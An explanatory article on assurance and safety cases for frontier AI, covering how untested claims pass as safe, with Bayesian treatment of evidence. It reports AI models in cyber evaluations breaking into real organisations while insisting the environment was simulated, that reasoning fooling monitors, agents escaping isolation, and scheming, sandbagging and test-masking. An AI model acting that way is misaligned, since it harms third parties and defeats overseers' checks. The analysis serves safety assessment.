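# Untested claims and known gaps in AI safety assurance arguments

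## What is an assurance case, and how does an unexamined claim differ from a known gap?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when that property is safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as holding only for a stated operational context, so a case for a model behind a monitored interface does not cover the same model once anyone can download it.

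The practice comes from industries in which failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted it. In several of the older industries, assurance had mostly meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own system might fail. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues write that the system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

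### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is a record of something people observed or worked out, such as a test result, a mathematical proof, an operating log or an expert's opinion. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several subclaims to their parent claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and most other recent writing on AI use these terms roughly this way.

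An assurance case forms a tree of claims. In the template for hacking risks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the claim near the top is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test this claim directly, so the developer first breaks it into subclaims, one for each way an attacker might use the model (decomposition), and then replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a set of test tasks (substitution). The claims at the bottom are ones an evaluation can settle, for example that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice at finding software flaws.

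Each of these steps depends on a further claim, called a side-claim. Decomposition works only if the list of attack routes is complete, and substitution works only if the test tasks resemble real attacks. Side-claims need evidence like any other claim, but they are easy to leave unsupported because an evaluation team can run every task on its list without asking whether the list was long enough.

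### Who writes a case, who reviews it, and why AI developers took it up

The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Companies fill these roles differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose severe risks without mitigations. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before outside release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. The company's own experts draft its Risk Reports, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. Outside review is required only in some circumstances, mainly when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits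 a lot.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can lower the quality of an argument when the developer writes it. An author who wants to release a product will tend to look where good results are likely. The case then fills with favourable evidence, and the areas nobody examined are easy to miss.

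AI developers adopted safety cases because they needed a way to justify a release and had no settled standard to follow. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, noted that researchers and legislators were calling for proof of safety without specifying what it should contain. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, companies committed to assessing the risks of their models, and sixteen of them promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework is a company-wide policy, while a safety case shows that a particular system is safe enough. Safety cases also suit a fast-changing technology because they let developers choose their assessment methods.

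The method fits AI imperfectly. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification and can list its likely failures beforehand. As Lee and colleagues stress, people discover what a large AI model can do only after training it, so any list of claims about it is provisional. Feakins and colleagues also object to how the AI field has used the method. In their reading, AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer found no problems at deployment, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. This criticism applies to untested claims because finding no problems is weak support for safety unless the reader also knows where the developer looked.

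### The inability argument

In the most common AI safety case so far, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harm. Goemans and colleagues define this inability argument as the claim that the system "is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Google's framework uses the same reasoning for every model below the capability thresholds. Google deems these models acceptable because they should lack the abilities that a severe harm would require.

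Clymer and colleagues describe the usual steps for arguing that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, lists strategies by which users or the model itself could cause one if nothing restrained the model. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do. Developers train the model further on these tasks to bring out whatever ability it has. If it still fails, they conclude that it cannot cause the catastrophe. This conclusion holds only if the extra training is good at drawing out hidden ability, the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues concede that the last premise could be hard to justify, since no team is likely to think of every strategy.

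Much of the evidence in an inability argument is the absence of dangerous results. But a model produces no dangerous result whether it tried a dangerous task and failed or was never asked to try. Only a record of the attempts can distinguish the two cases, and for some harms no such record can exist before release. For example, a developer cannot list new kinds of cyberattack in advance, so for these Goemans and colleagues rely instead on monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case.

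Other arguments apply once a model is capable of harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards stop the model or its users from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but reliably will not. Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust. They expected developers to move from inability towards the other arguments as models improved, and that move is under way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, judge that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems, pointing to the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A control argument creates many more claims to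 check, because the developer must claim, at a minimum, that each safeguard in the case exists and works.

### Four states of a claim

A claim is true or false regardless of what anyone knows about it, but a reviewer has only the evidence, which can be in one of four states. The logician Nuel Belnap identified the same four in 1975, when he considered how a computer should answer questions using information from several fallible sources. The sources may have reported only that a statement is true, only that it is false, both, or nothing.

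A claim is *supported* when the evidence favours it and nothing significant contradicts it. The right response is to keep the claim, but only for the conditions the testers covered. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues apply this limit in a worked safety case for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company. If the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions change, the agent loses its right to merge code until the company has repeated the validation.

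A *known gap* is a claim that someone examined and found false, because a safeguard is absent or fails. The developer needs to build the missing safeguard, fix the failing one, or withdraw the claim and support the conclusion another way. More testing before then would only confirm that the claim is false.

A claim is *conflicting* when the results disagree about it. Reconciling them requires finding out why. The attackers may have used different techniques, or the safeguard may have changed between two rounds of tests. Until someone finds the reason, an average of the results may not describe any situation the system will face.

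An *unexamined* claim has no evidence for or against it. The response is to test it before trying to repair it, because it may have no flaw.

A claim can have a document attached to it and still be unexamined. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test result is correct. Suppose the engineers thoroughly validated the oracle on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The validation report is genuine but provides no evidence about the changed requirements, so the claim is unexamined for those requirements, even though the diagram of the case shows evidence beneath it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this kind of defect, in which the evidence is insufficient or about the wrong thing, from evidence that contradicts the claim, and only contradicting evidence makes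 a known gap.

The fictional robotics company's case openly records its known gaps. Much of its evidence is marked "To be gathered", including the evidence that the company can suspend the agent and withdraw its code after an alarm. That entry also describes the missing test, which is to set off a real alarm, run the procedure, and record how long suspension takes and whether the quarantine catches everything it should. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues insist that an unresolved doubt marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, and should not count as a sign that the case will fail. This view is workable because the company is deciding whether to pay for further work on the controls, and a list of gaps is useful for that decision. If the company were deciding whether to deploy the agent, the same gaps would be a reason not to.

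### The running example

A smaller invented case makes it possible to compare methods on the same facts. A company wants to release a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software for a user. The top claim is that the agent's safeguards keep the risk of serious harm acceptable. There are four safeguards, and if any one fails, the top claim no longer follows.

| Safeguard | Evidence | State of the claim that it works |
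|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter, which blocks harmful requests | Stopped 60 of 60 attempts, all of them single requests in English | Supported |
| B. Screening of the traffic between the agent and its plug-ins | Does not exist; 0 of 10 attempts stopped | Known gap |
| C. Action monitor, which catches harmful actions | Caught 45 of 50 in one test campaign and 5 of 50 in another | Conflicting |
| D. Shutdown procedure, which halts the agent | No tests | Unexamined |

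Safeguard A only partly fits its label. The filter succeeded in all sixty tests, which supports the claim for single requests in English. Nobody tested other languages or a harmful request spread over a long conversation. If the claim in the case is simply "the filter blocks harmful requests", part of it is as unexamined as D. Real claims often combine tested and unexamined parts.

Raw counts make D, the untested shutdown procedure, easy to misread. A list of recorded failures has 10 entries for B, 50 for C, and none for A or D, so someone who looks only at failures will group D with A, the best-tested safeguard in the case. A list of recorded successes is also misleading because it has no entries for B or D. It makes D, which may work perfectly, look the same as B, which does not exist.

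The company should not release the agent now, because B alone defeats the top claim. D becomes decisive if the company builds the missing screening and tests it well, and its engineers explain the two campaigns and fix the monitor. Those steps would resolve every recorded problem and leave D, a claim that never produced a bad result, as the only obstacle to release.

### The test for each method

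Developers often state the top claim of a safety case as a flat yes or no. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that such a claim leaves the decision-maker asking how much confidence it deserves. People have proposed very different ways of answering, among them a single probability, a range of probabilities, a rank, a list of remaining doubts and a plain label. Two questions apply to all of them:

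- Does the method tell D from A, B and C?
- Does it keep D from counting towards acceptance?

A method can pass on one question and fail on the other. For example, one rule treats anything the developer has not shown to work as broken. This follows naturally from the presumption that a system is unsafe, and it keeps D from helping the agent through review. But it also gives D the same mark as B, so the company might spend months replacing a shutdown procedure that an afternoon's drill would have shown to be sound. The opposite failure occurs when a method records D accurately on its own line but then merges all four lines into one overall score, in which good results elsewhere make up for the missing test.

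## How have untested claims passed as safe in aviation and AI?

The Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force had flown since 1969, passed a full safety review despite an unexamined hazard. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official inquiry, ruled out enemy fire and blamed leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

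### The Nimrod safety case

British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod had one. The contractor BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books. In that report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary, in which he explained how the safety case missed the hazard.

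BAE Systems had to identify the aircraft's hazards, assess each one and say how to reduce the risk. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some in both groups. One of those in both was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot-air ducts where, in Haddon-Cave's view, the fire on XV230 started. Nobody had properly assessed H73, so the claim that its risk was acceptable was unexamined, like the claim in the coding agent example that the shutdown procedure works.

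At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many with only a vague recommendation for "further work". The project team might have corrected this impression by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it did not, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

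The project team then classed H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the explosion risk was graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action. Classing the hazard as "Tolerable" did more damage than the incomplete work before it, because it hid the fact that there was work left to do. A hazard marked "Tolerable" looks as though someone studied it and found the risk acceptable, so a later reader has no reason to reopen it.

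Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. A long accident-free record is evidence of safety, but only for the aircraft as it was during those years. British Aerospace had added a further hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave judged that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The combination of equipment that probably destroyed XV230 had therefore been in service for about twelve years when work on the safety case began in 2001, less than half of the record that people were relying on. In November 2004, while that work was going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

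He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would write them to find dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, now explicitly puts the burden of proof on the safety case. That rule alone would not have been enough in 2004, because the people who signed off the Nimrod case thought it had provided the proof.

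### The external review of DeepMind's scheming case

QinetiQ approved a safety case it had not read. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what outsiders can find when they examine every step of one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person.

The case, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. To do so, the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. Lacking either one would rule out such harm. DeepMind tested both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

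Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that early opinions would not influence the group. They then worked out what the case was supposed to cover, checked its logic, modelled the system, looked for ways the AI could cause harm and weighed the evidence.

Some of the problems were in the top claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also described the setting only as "internal deployment", which is too vague to test whether a model is safe there. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people depend on.

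DeepMind relied on the claim that humans under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm to set how stealthy an AI would have to be to cause such harm. If oversight stops everyone except the most skilled human saboteurs, an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those saboteurs. The case listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. Someone who read only the diagram would have thought the claim was supported.

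The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike accident contradicts the claim as they defined its terms. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim worded this generally, but it does not show that oversight at Google is weak, because the safety case did not describe that oversight in enough detail for anyone to judge.

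The tests also covered less than the conclusion required. The reviewers described a typical deployed AI agent as having eleven components, including its memory, its tools, its monitors and the people who can stop it. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. The other ten could matter a great deal, because a model that seems to know little about its surroundings in a short test could learn more from its instructions, its stored memory and the files it reads at work. DeepMind had not published its own description of the agent, so some of these ten components may not match the system it had in mind.

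The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about the model's performance on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported claims about what it could do in deployment. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases, which are arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. They brainstormed possible objections, picked the three most promising and set each one out as claims, arguments and evidence. In the first they challenged the reliance on test results, and in the second the reliance on human oversight. In the third they argued that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it. Writing an objection out in full lets readers check it too. The second counter-case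 includes specific reasons why oversight might fail, for instance that an AI can produce more output than people can realistically review, which makes it harder to dismiss than a loose remark that "oversight might fail".

DeepMind took little part in the review. It clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers describe their paper as a first response in what could become a longer exchange between a developer and its critics.

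There are reasons to be lenient towards DeepMind. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, which is partly why they could criticise it in such detail. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and they applied the standards of a deployment decision. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or had published it as research. An unsupported premise in a research paper is a topic for further work, but if DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model, that premise was an unexamined claim that had passed as safe.

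The reviewers reported gaps in their own review. At the end of the project, they reread the doubts they had written down when they first read the case and found that nobody had followed up on several of them. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial.

### The test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, a false assumption about safety tests led to real break-ins. Anthropic regularly tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. The models run without the usual safeguards against misuse, because the tests are meant to measure what they can do. This is acceptable only if the test environment is sealed off from the outside world.

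In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, neither company knew that the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

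None of the three organisations had given a warning either. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them by the time of the disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. People could easily have mistaken the lack of complaints for evidence that the environment was secure.

Anthropic discovered the problem only because it went looking after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which an ordinary connection check would probably not have found. Anthropic's models, however, used a path that was already open. A third incident that summer differed from both because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access for a test in which it took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

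Anthropic's investigation then ran into the same difficulty as its tests. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reported that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. The July report gave the number of runs searched, but readers had no way of knowing that some were missing.

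Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents shows that the method can detect incidents of this kind, which makes the result much more reassuring than if the search had found nothing.

In the September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a conclusion. In July, it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation, and classed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the model's own values and judgement. Its evidence was largely what the models had written in their reasoning. Investigators later replayed parts of one run with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became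 more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said.

The models' mistaken reasoning could also mislead other safeguards. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too.

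Anthropic had seen no warning of behaviour this severe in its tests before release. It explains that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

### Four routes from untested to safe

These cases differ in most respects, but untested claims passed as safe in them by four routes.

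An untested claim can pass as safe because the record has no entry for what nobody tested. Anthropic's first search left out a set of runs, and its test suite had no exercise like the ones that went wrong. This route is the hardest for a reviewer to detect because a careful reader will find nothing wrong with the document. Reviewers can find a missing entry by comparing the document with a list from another source. DeepMind's reviewers therefore recommend that outsiders independently work out how a system could cause harm, then compare their answer with the developer's.

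An untested claim can pass as safe when someone states an assumption as fact and others build on it as if someone had checked. "There is no internet access" was such a statement, and so was the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs. An engineer can check for internet access from a test machine in minutes, but finding out how well a large company's oversight works could take months. When a claim is stated as fact, a reviewer can ask who established it and when.

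Some claims have passed on a test that would have given a good result whether or not the claim was true. Such a result should not raise anyone's confidence. QinetiQ had not read the reports it approved, so it would have approved them whatever they contained. A capability test has the same defect if the model is hiding its abilities, although the reviewers of DeepMind's case did not find that Gemini was doing so. The remedy is to try the check on something known to be bad, as happened when Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again. Approvals like QinetiQ's may become more common. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers are under pressure to move faster and increasingly use AI to write safety documents, which can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the risk.

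A summary can omit a gap that appears in the full record, so the decision-maker doesn't see it. In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave found that the omission was deliberate, but ordinary editing can have the same effect. DeepMind wrote in its paper's abstract that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but in the diagram of the argument it wrote that the model "could not" cause severe harm. The reviewers noticed the missing qualification by comparing the two.

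The coding agent's untested shutdown procedure could pass by any of these routes:

| Route | How the shutdown procedure passes as safe | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | The results table has rows only for safeguards with test results | Compare the table with the list of safeguards in the design |
| Assumption stated as fact | The system description reads "operators can halt the agent at any time" | Ask for the record of someone halting it |
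| Test that could not have failed | Engineers press the button and see "shutdown requested", a message that appears even if the agent keeps running | Check whether a busy agent has actually stopped |
| Summary that drops open items | The board reads that "all completed tests of the shutdown procedure passed", when there were none | Ask how many tests there were |

The first, second and fourth checks would only show that nobody knows whether the procedure works, and the company would still have to run a proper drill. The third check is a small version of that drill, so it could also turn the claim into a known gap.

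## What does a single probability say about a claim nobody has tested?

A probability is the most familiar way to state how much confidence a claim deserves. In an assurance case, it is usually a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person believes the claim given the information they have. Two people can assign different probabilities without either making a mistake, if each is consistent and updates properly on new evidence.

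Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

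A high posterior can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that it may be high only because the prior was high and the evidence added little. An engineer who is 95% sure that the coding agent's shutdown procedure works will still be 95% sure if nobody ever tests it. In a report to the board, that 95% looks the same as a figure based on a month of drills.

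### The rule of succession

Someone with no opinion about a safeguard still needs a prior. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one that remains in use. Suppose the safeguard stops each harmful attempt with some unknown probability p, and that before any testing every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. After r successes in n attempts, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by the chance that this value would have produced those results, which is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The probability that the safeguard stops the next attempt is the average of p under the new weights:

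∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, nearly everything cancels, which leaves the rule of succession:

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record gives the same answer. For the coding agent, with the monitor's two test campaigns pooled, the results are:

| Safeguard | Attempts stopped | Calculation | Probability of stopping the next attempt |
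|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter | 60 of 60 | 61/62 | 0.984 |
| B. Plug-in screening | 0 of 10 | 1/12 | 0.083 |
| C. Action monitor | 50 of 100 | 51/102 | 0.5 |
| D. Shutdown procedure | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

These are probabilities about the next attempt. To turn them into a probability that "the safeguard works", someone must first decide how often a working safeguard may fail.

The figure of 0.083 for B is too high. The company knows that the screening does not exist, so the chance that it stops anything is zero. The rule gives 0.083 because it uses only the counts.

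C and D both score 0.5, but C has a hundred results split evenly between successes and failures, while D has none and its score is the average of the prior. A developer who believed that most shutdown procedures work might start from a prior with an average of 0.9, equivalent to nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. D would then score 0.9 without any tests. The same change would move A only from 0.984 to 0.986, because its sixty real results outweigh the ten imaginary ones.

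### The distribution behind the number

Bayesians reply that nobody should report the average alone. The full posterior is a distribution over all the values p might have. For D it is flat, and its central 95% runs from 0.025 to 0.975. For C, with the two campaigns pooled, the central 95% runs only from about 0.40 to 0.60. Because D's distribution is wider, ten successes in a row would raise its average from 0.5 to 0.917, but would raise C's only to 0.545.

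The physicist E. T. Jaynes would give a probability of about one half both to heads on the next toss of a carefully examined penny and to the claim that there was once life on Mars. A few more tosses would hardly change the first probability, but a single fossil would greatly increase the second. Jaynes represented this difference with what he called the A_p distribution. *Ap distribution* (2024), an essay introducing the idea, describes it as a way to give a probability about a probability.

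The reply works for D, whose flat curve accurately represents ignorance. It works less well for C, whose narrow curve around 0.5 depends on treating all hundred attempts as draws from one situation. The monitor caught 45 of 50 attempts in one campaign and 5 of 50 in the other, both far from half. If each campaign has its own catch rate, with a uniform prior on each, the rule of succession gives 0.885 for the first and 0.115 for the second. This two-rate model assigns the recorded results a probability hundreds of trillions of times higher than the pooled model does. If the next attempt is equally likely to resemble either campaign, the average is still exactly 0.5, but the distribution has two peaks with almost nothing between them. The pooled curve suggests a monitor that reliably catches half of all harmful actions, but an engineer who saw the two peaks would investigate what differed between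 the campaigns.

A distribution also helps only if it reaches the person who decides. For a bet on one attempt, only the average matters, so C and D are equally good bets. The spread matters because the company can instead wait and run a test, and a test of D is likely to change the probability a lot.

### When the absence of bad results is evidence

Neither the shutdown procedure nor the refusal filter has ever produced a bad result. Whether this is evidence of safety depends on how likely a bad result would have been if they were faulty.

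Suppose a system has a prior probability of 0.5 of being safe and takes a test that every safe system passes. If an unsafe system would also pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of safety to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.526. If an unsafe system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.909. The test report could be identical in both cases. Without a test, safe and unsafe systems are equally certain to show no bad result, so the probability stays at 0.5.

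The prior still matters when the test is good. If the prior had been 0.01, passing the stronger test would have raised the probability only to about 0.09.

A confirmation measure separates what the evidence contributed from what people believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several, including one that I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

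log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which by Bayes' rule equals the change in the logarithm of the odds. It is positive when the evidence favours the claim, negative when the evidence counts against it, and zero when the evidence is irrelevant. In base 10, the stronger pass scores 1 and the weaker one 0.046. Scores from independent pieces of evidence add up, so about 22 independent weak passes would equal one strong pass. Running the same weak test 22 times would not provide as much evidence, because a test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again.

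Good's measure is zero for a shutdown test whose "shutdown requested" message appears whether or not the agent stops. It stays zero however many times engineers repeat the test, even if an engineer's prior confidence is 0.95.

But a total score can fail to distinguish C from D, as the rule of succession does. Suppose a working monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, a broken one catches 10%, and the attempts are independent. The first campaign then scores about +38 and the second about −38. Their sum is zero, the same score as an untested safeguard. The conflict is visible only if the company reports the two scores separately.

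The hard part is estimating how often an unsafe system would pass. Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in this difficulty because it makes assessors consider how the same evidence could arise if the claim were false. Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), suggests that experts who cannot give exact figures could choose from verbal levels, with "confident" standing for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. Engineers can sometimes get a better estimate by measuring. For example, they could break a copy of the shutdown procedure in twenty different ways and run the drill on each. If two broken versions passed, 10% would be a reasonable first estimate, though real faults may be subtler than the ones engineers think to plant.

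Measurement is harder when the system can recognise a test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem" and warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation. He adds that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Masking usually just makes an unsafe model pass nearly as often as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a pass is only weak evidence of safety. A pass would count against safety only if an unsafe model were more likely to pass than a safe one, which could happen if safe models made occasional honest mistakes and a deceptive model took care to avoid them. If a safe model had a 95% chance of passing and an unsafe one 99%, a pass would lower the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

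Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example of the same kind from Good, in which seeing a black raven is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, though it looks like support. There are two possible worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. Black ravens are about ten times as common in the second world, where the claim is false, so if the two worlds were equally likely at first, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

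The way records are collected can also hide bad results. During the same war, the American air force counted bullet holes on aircraft returning from combat to decide where to add armour. The engines had 1.11 holes per square foot and the fuselage 1.73, so the fuselage seemed to need armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines instead, because aircraft hit there were less likely to return and be counted. A company that learns about failed shutdowns only from agents that later respond to its messages would likewise miss failures among agents that never respond.

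### What sixty clean tests rule out

The refusal filter's perfect score does not establish that its failure rate is zero. Surgeons may be tempted to draw the same conclusion about an operation that has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb for them. After n patients without a complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30.

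The rule follows from the chance of n independent trials without a failure, which is (1 − f)ⁿ if the true failure rate is f. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

For the filter, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, so sixty successes are compatible with a filter that misses one harmful request in twenty. The shutdown procedure has no bound because it has had no trials, and every failure rate up to 100% fits that record equally well. The bound thus clearly separates D from A, but it does not apply to B and C, which have failed in tests.

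Even a long clean record is weaker evidence of future success than people expect. If the filter has stopped all sixty attempts so far, a uniform prior gives a 61/121 chance, barely more than one half, that it will stop all of the next sixty. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to airliners, whose critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours. Without other information, testers would need about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or roughly 115,000 years.

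The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, the failure rate is constant, and testers drew the trials at random from the situations in which the system will be used. The filter's tests probably meet none of these assumptions. They also give no upper limit on the failure rate for anything other than single requests in English. If the testers had written six basic requests and reworded each ten times, the evidence might be closer to six trials than sixty, and an exact calculation for six trials gives an upper limit of 39%.

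Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. If the filter misses 1% of the variations someone might try, an attacker who independently tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Navaie objects more generally that no set of tests can "close the denominator of the failure probability", because the possible inputs to a capable AI system are effectively unlimited. A bound can still be sound for a narrow, well-defined set of requests, but the claim must then cover only those requests.

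It is also unsafe to use an upper limit as if it were the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full posterior. For example, a company that entered the 5% upper limit as the new filter's miss rate in a budget model might switch to an older filter known to miss 2%, even if the new one was better.

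### Conservative Bayesian inference

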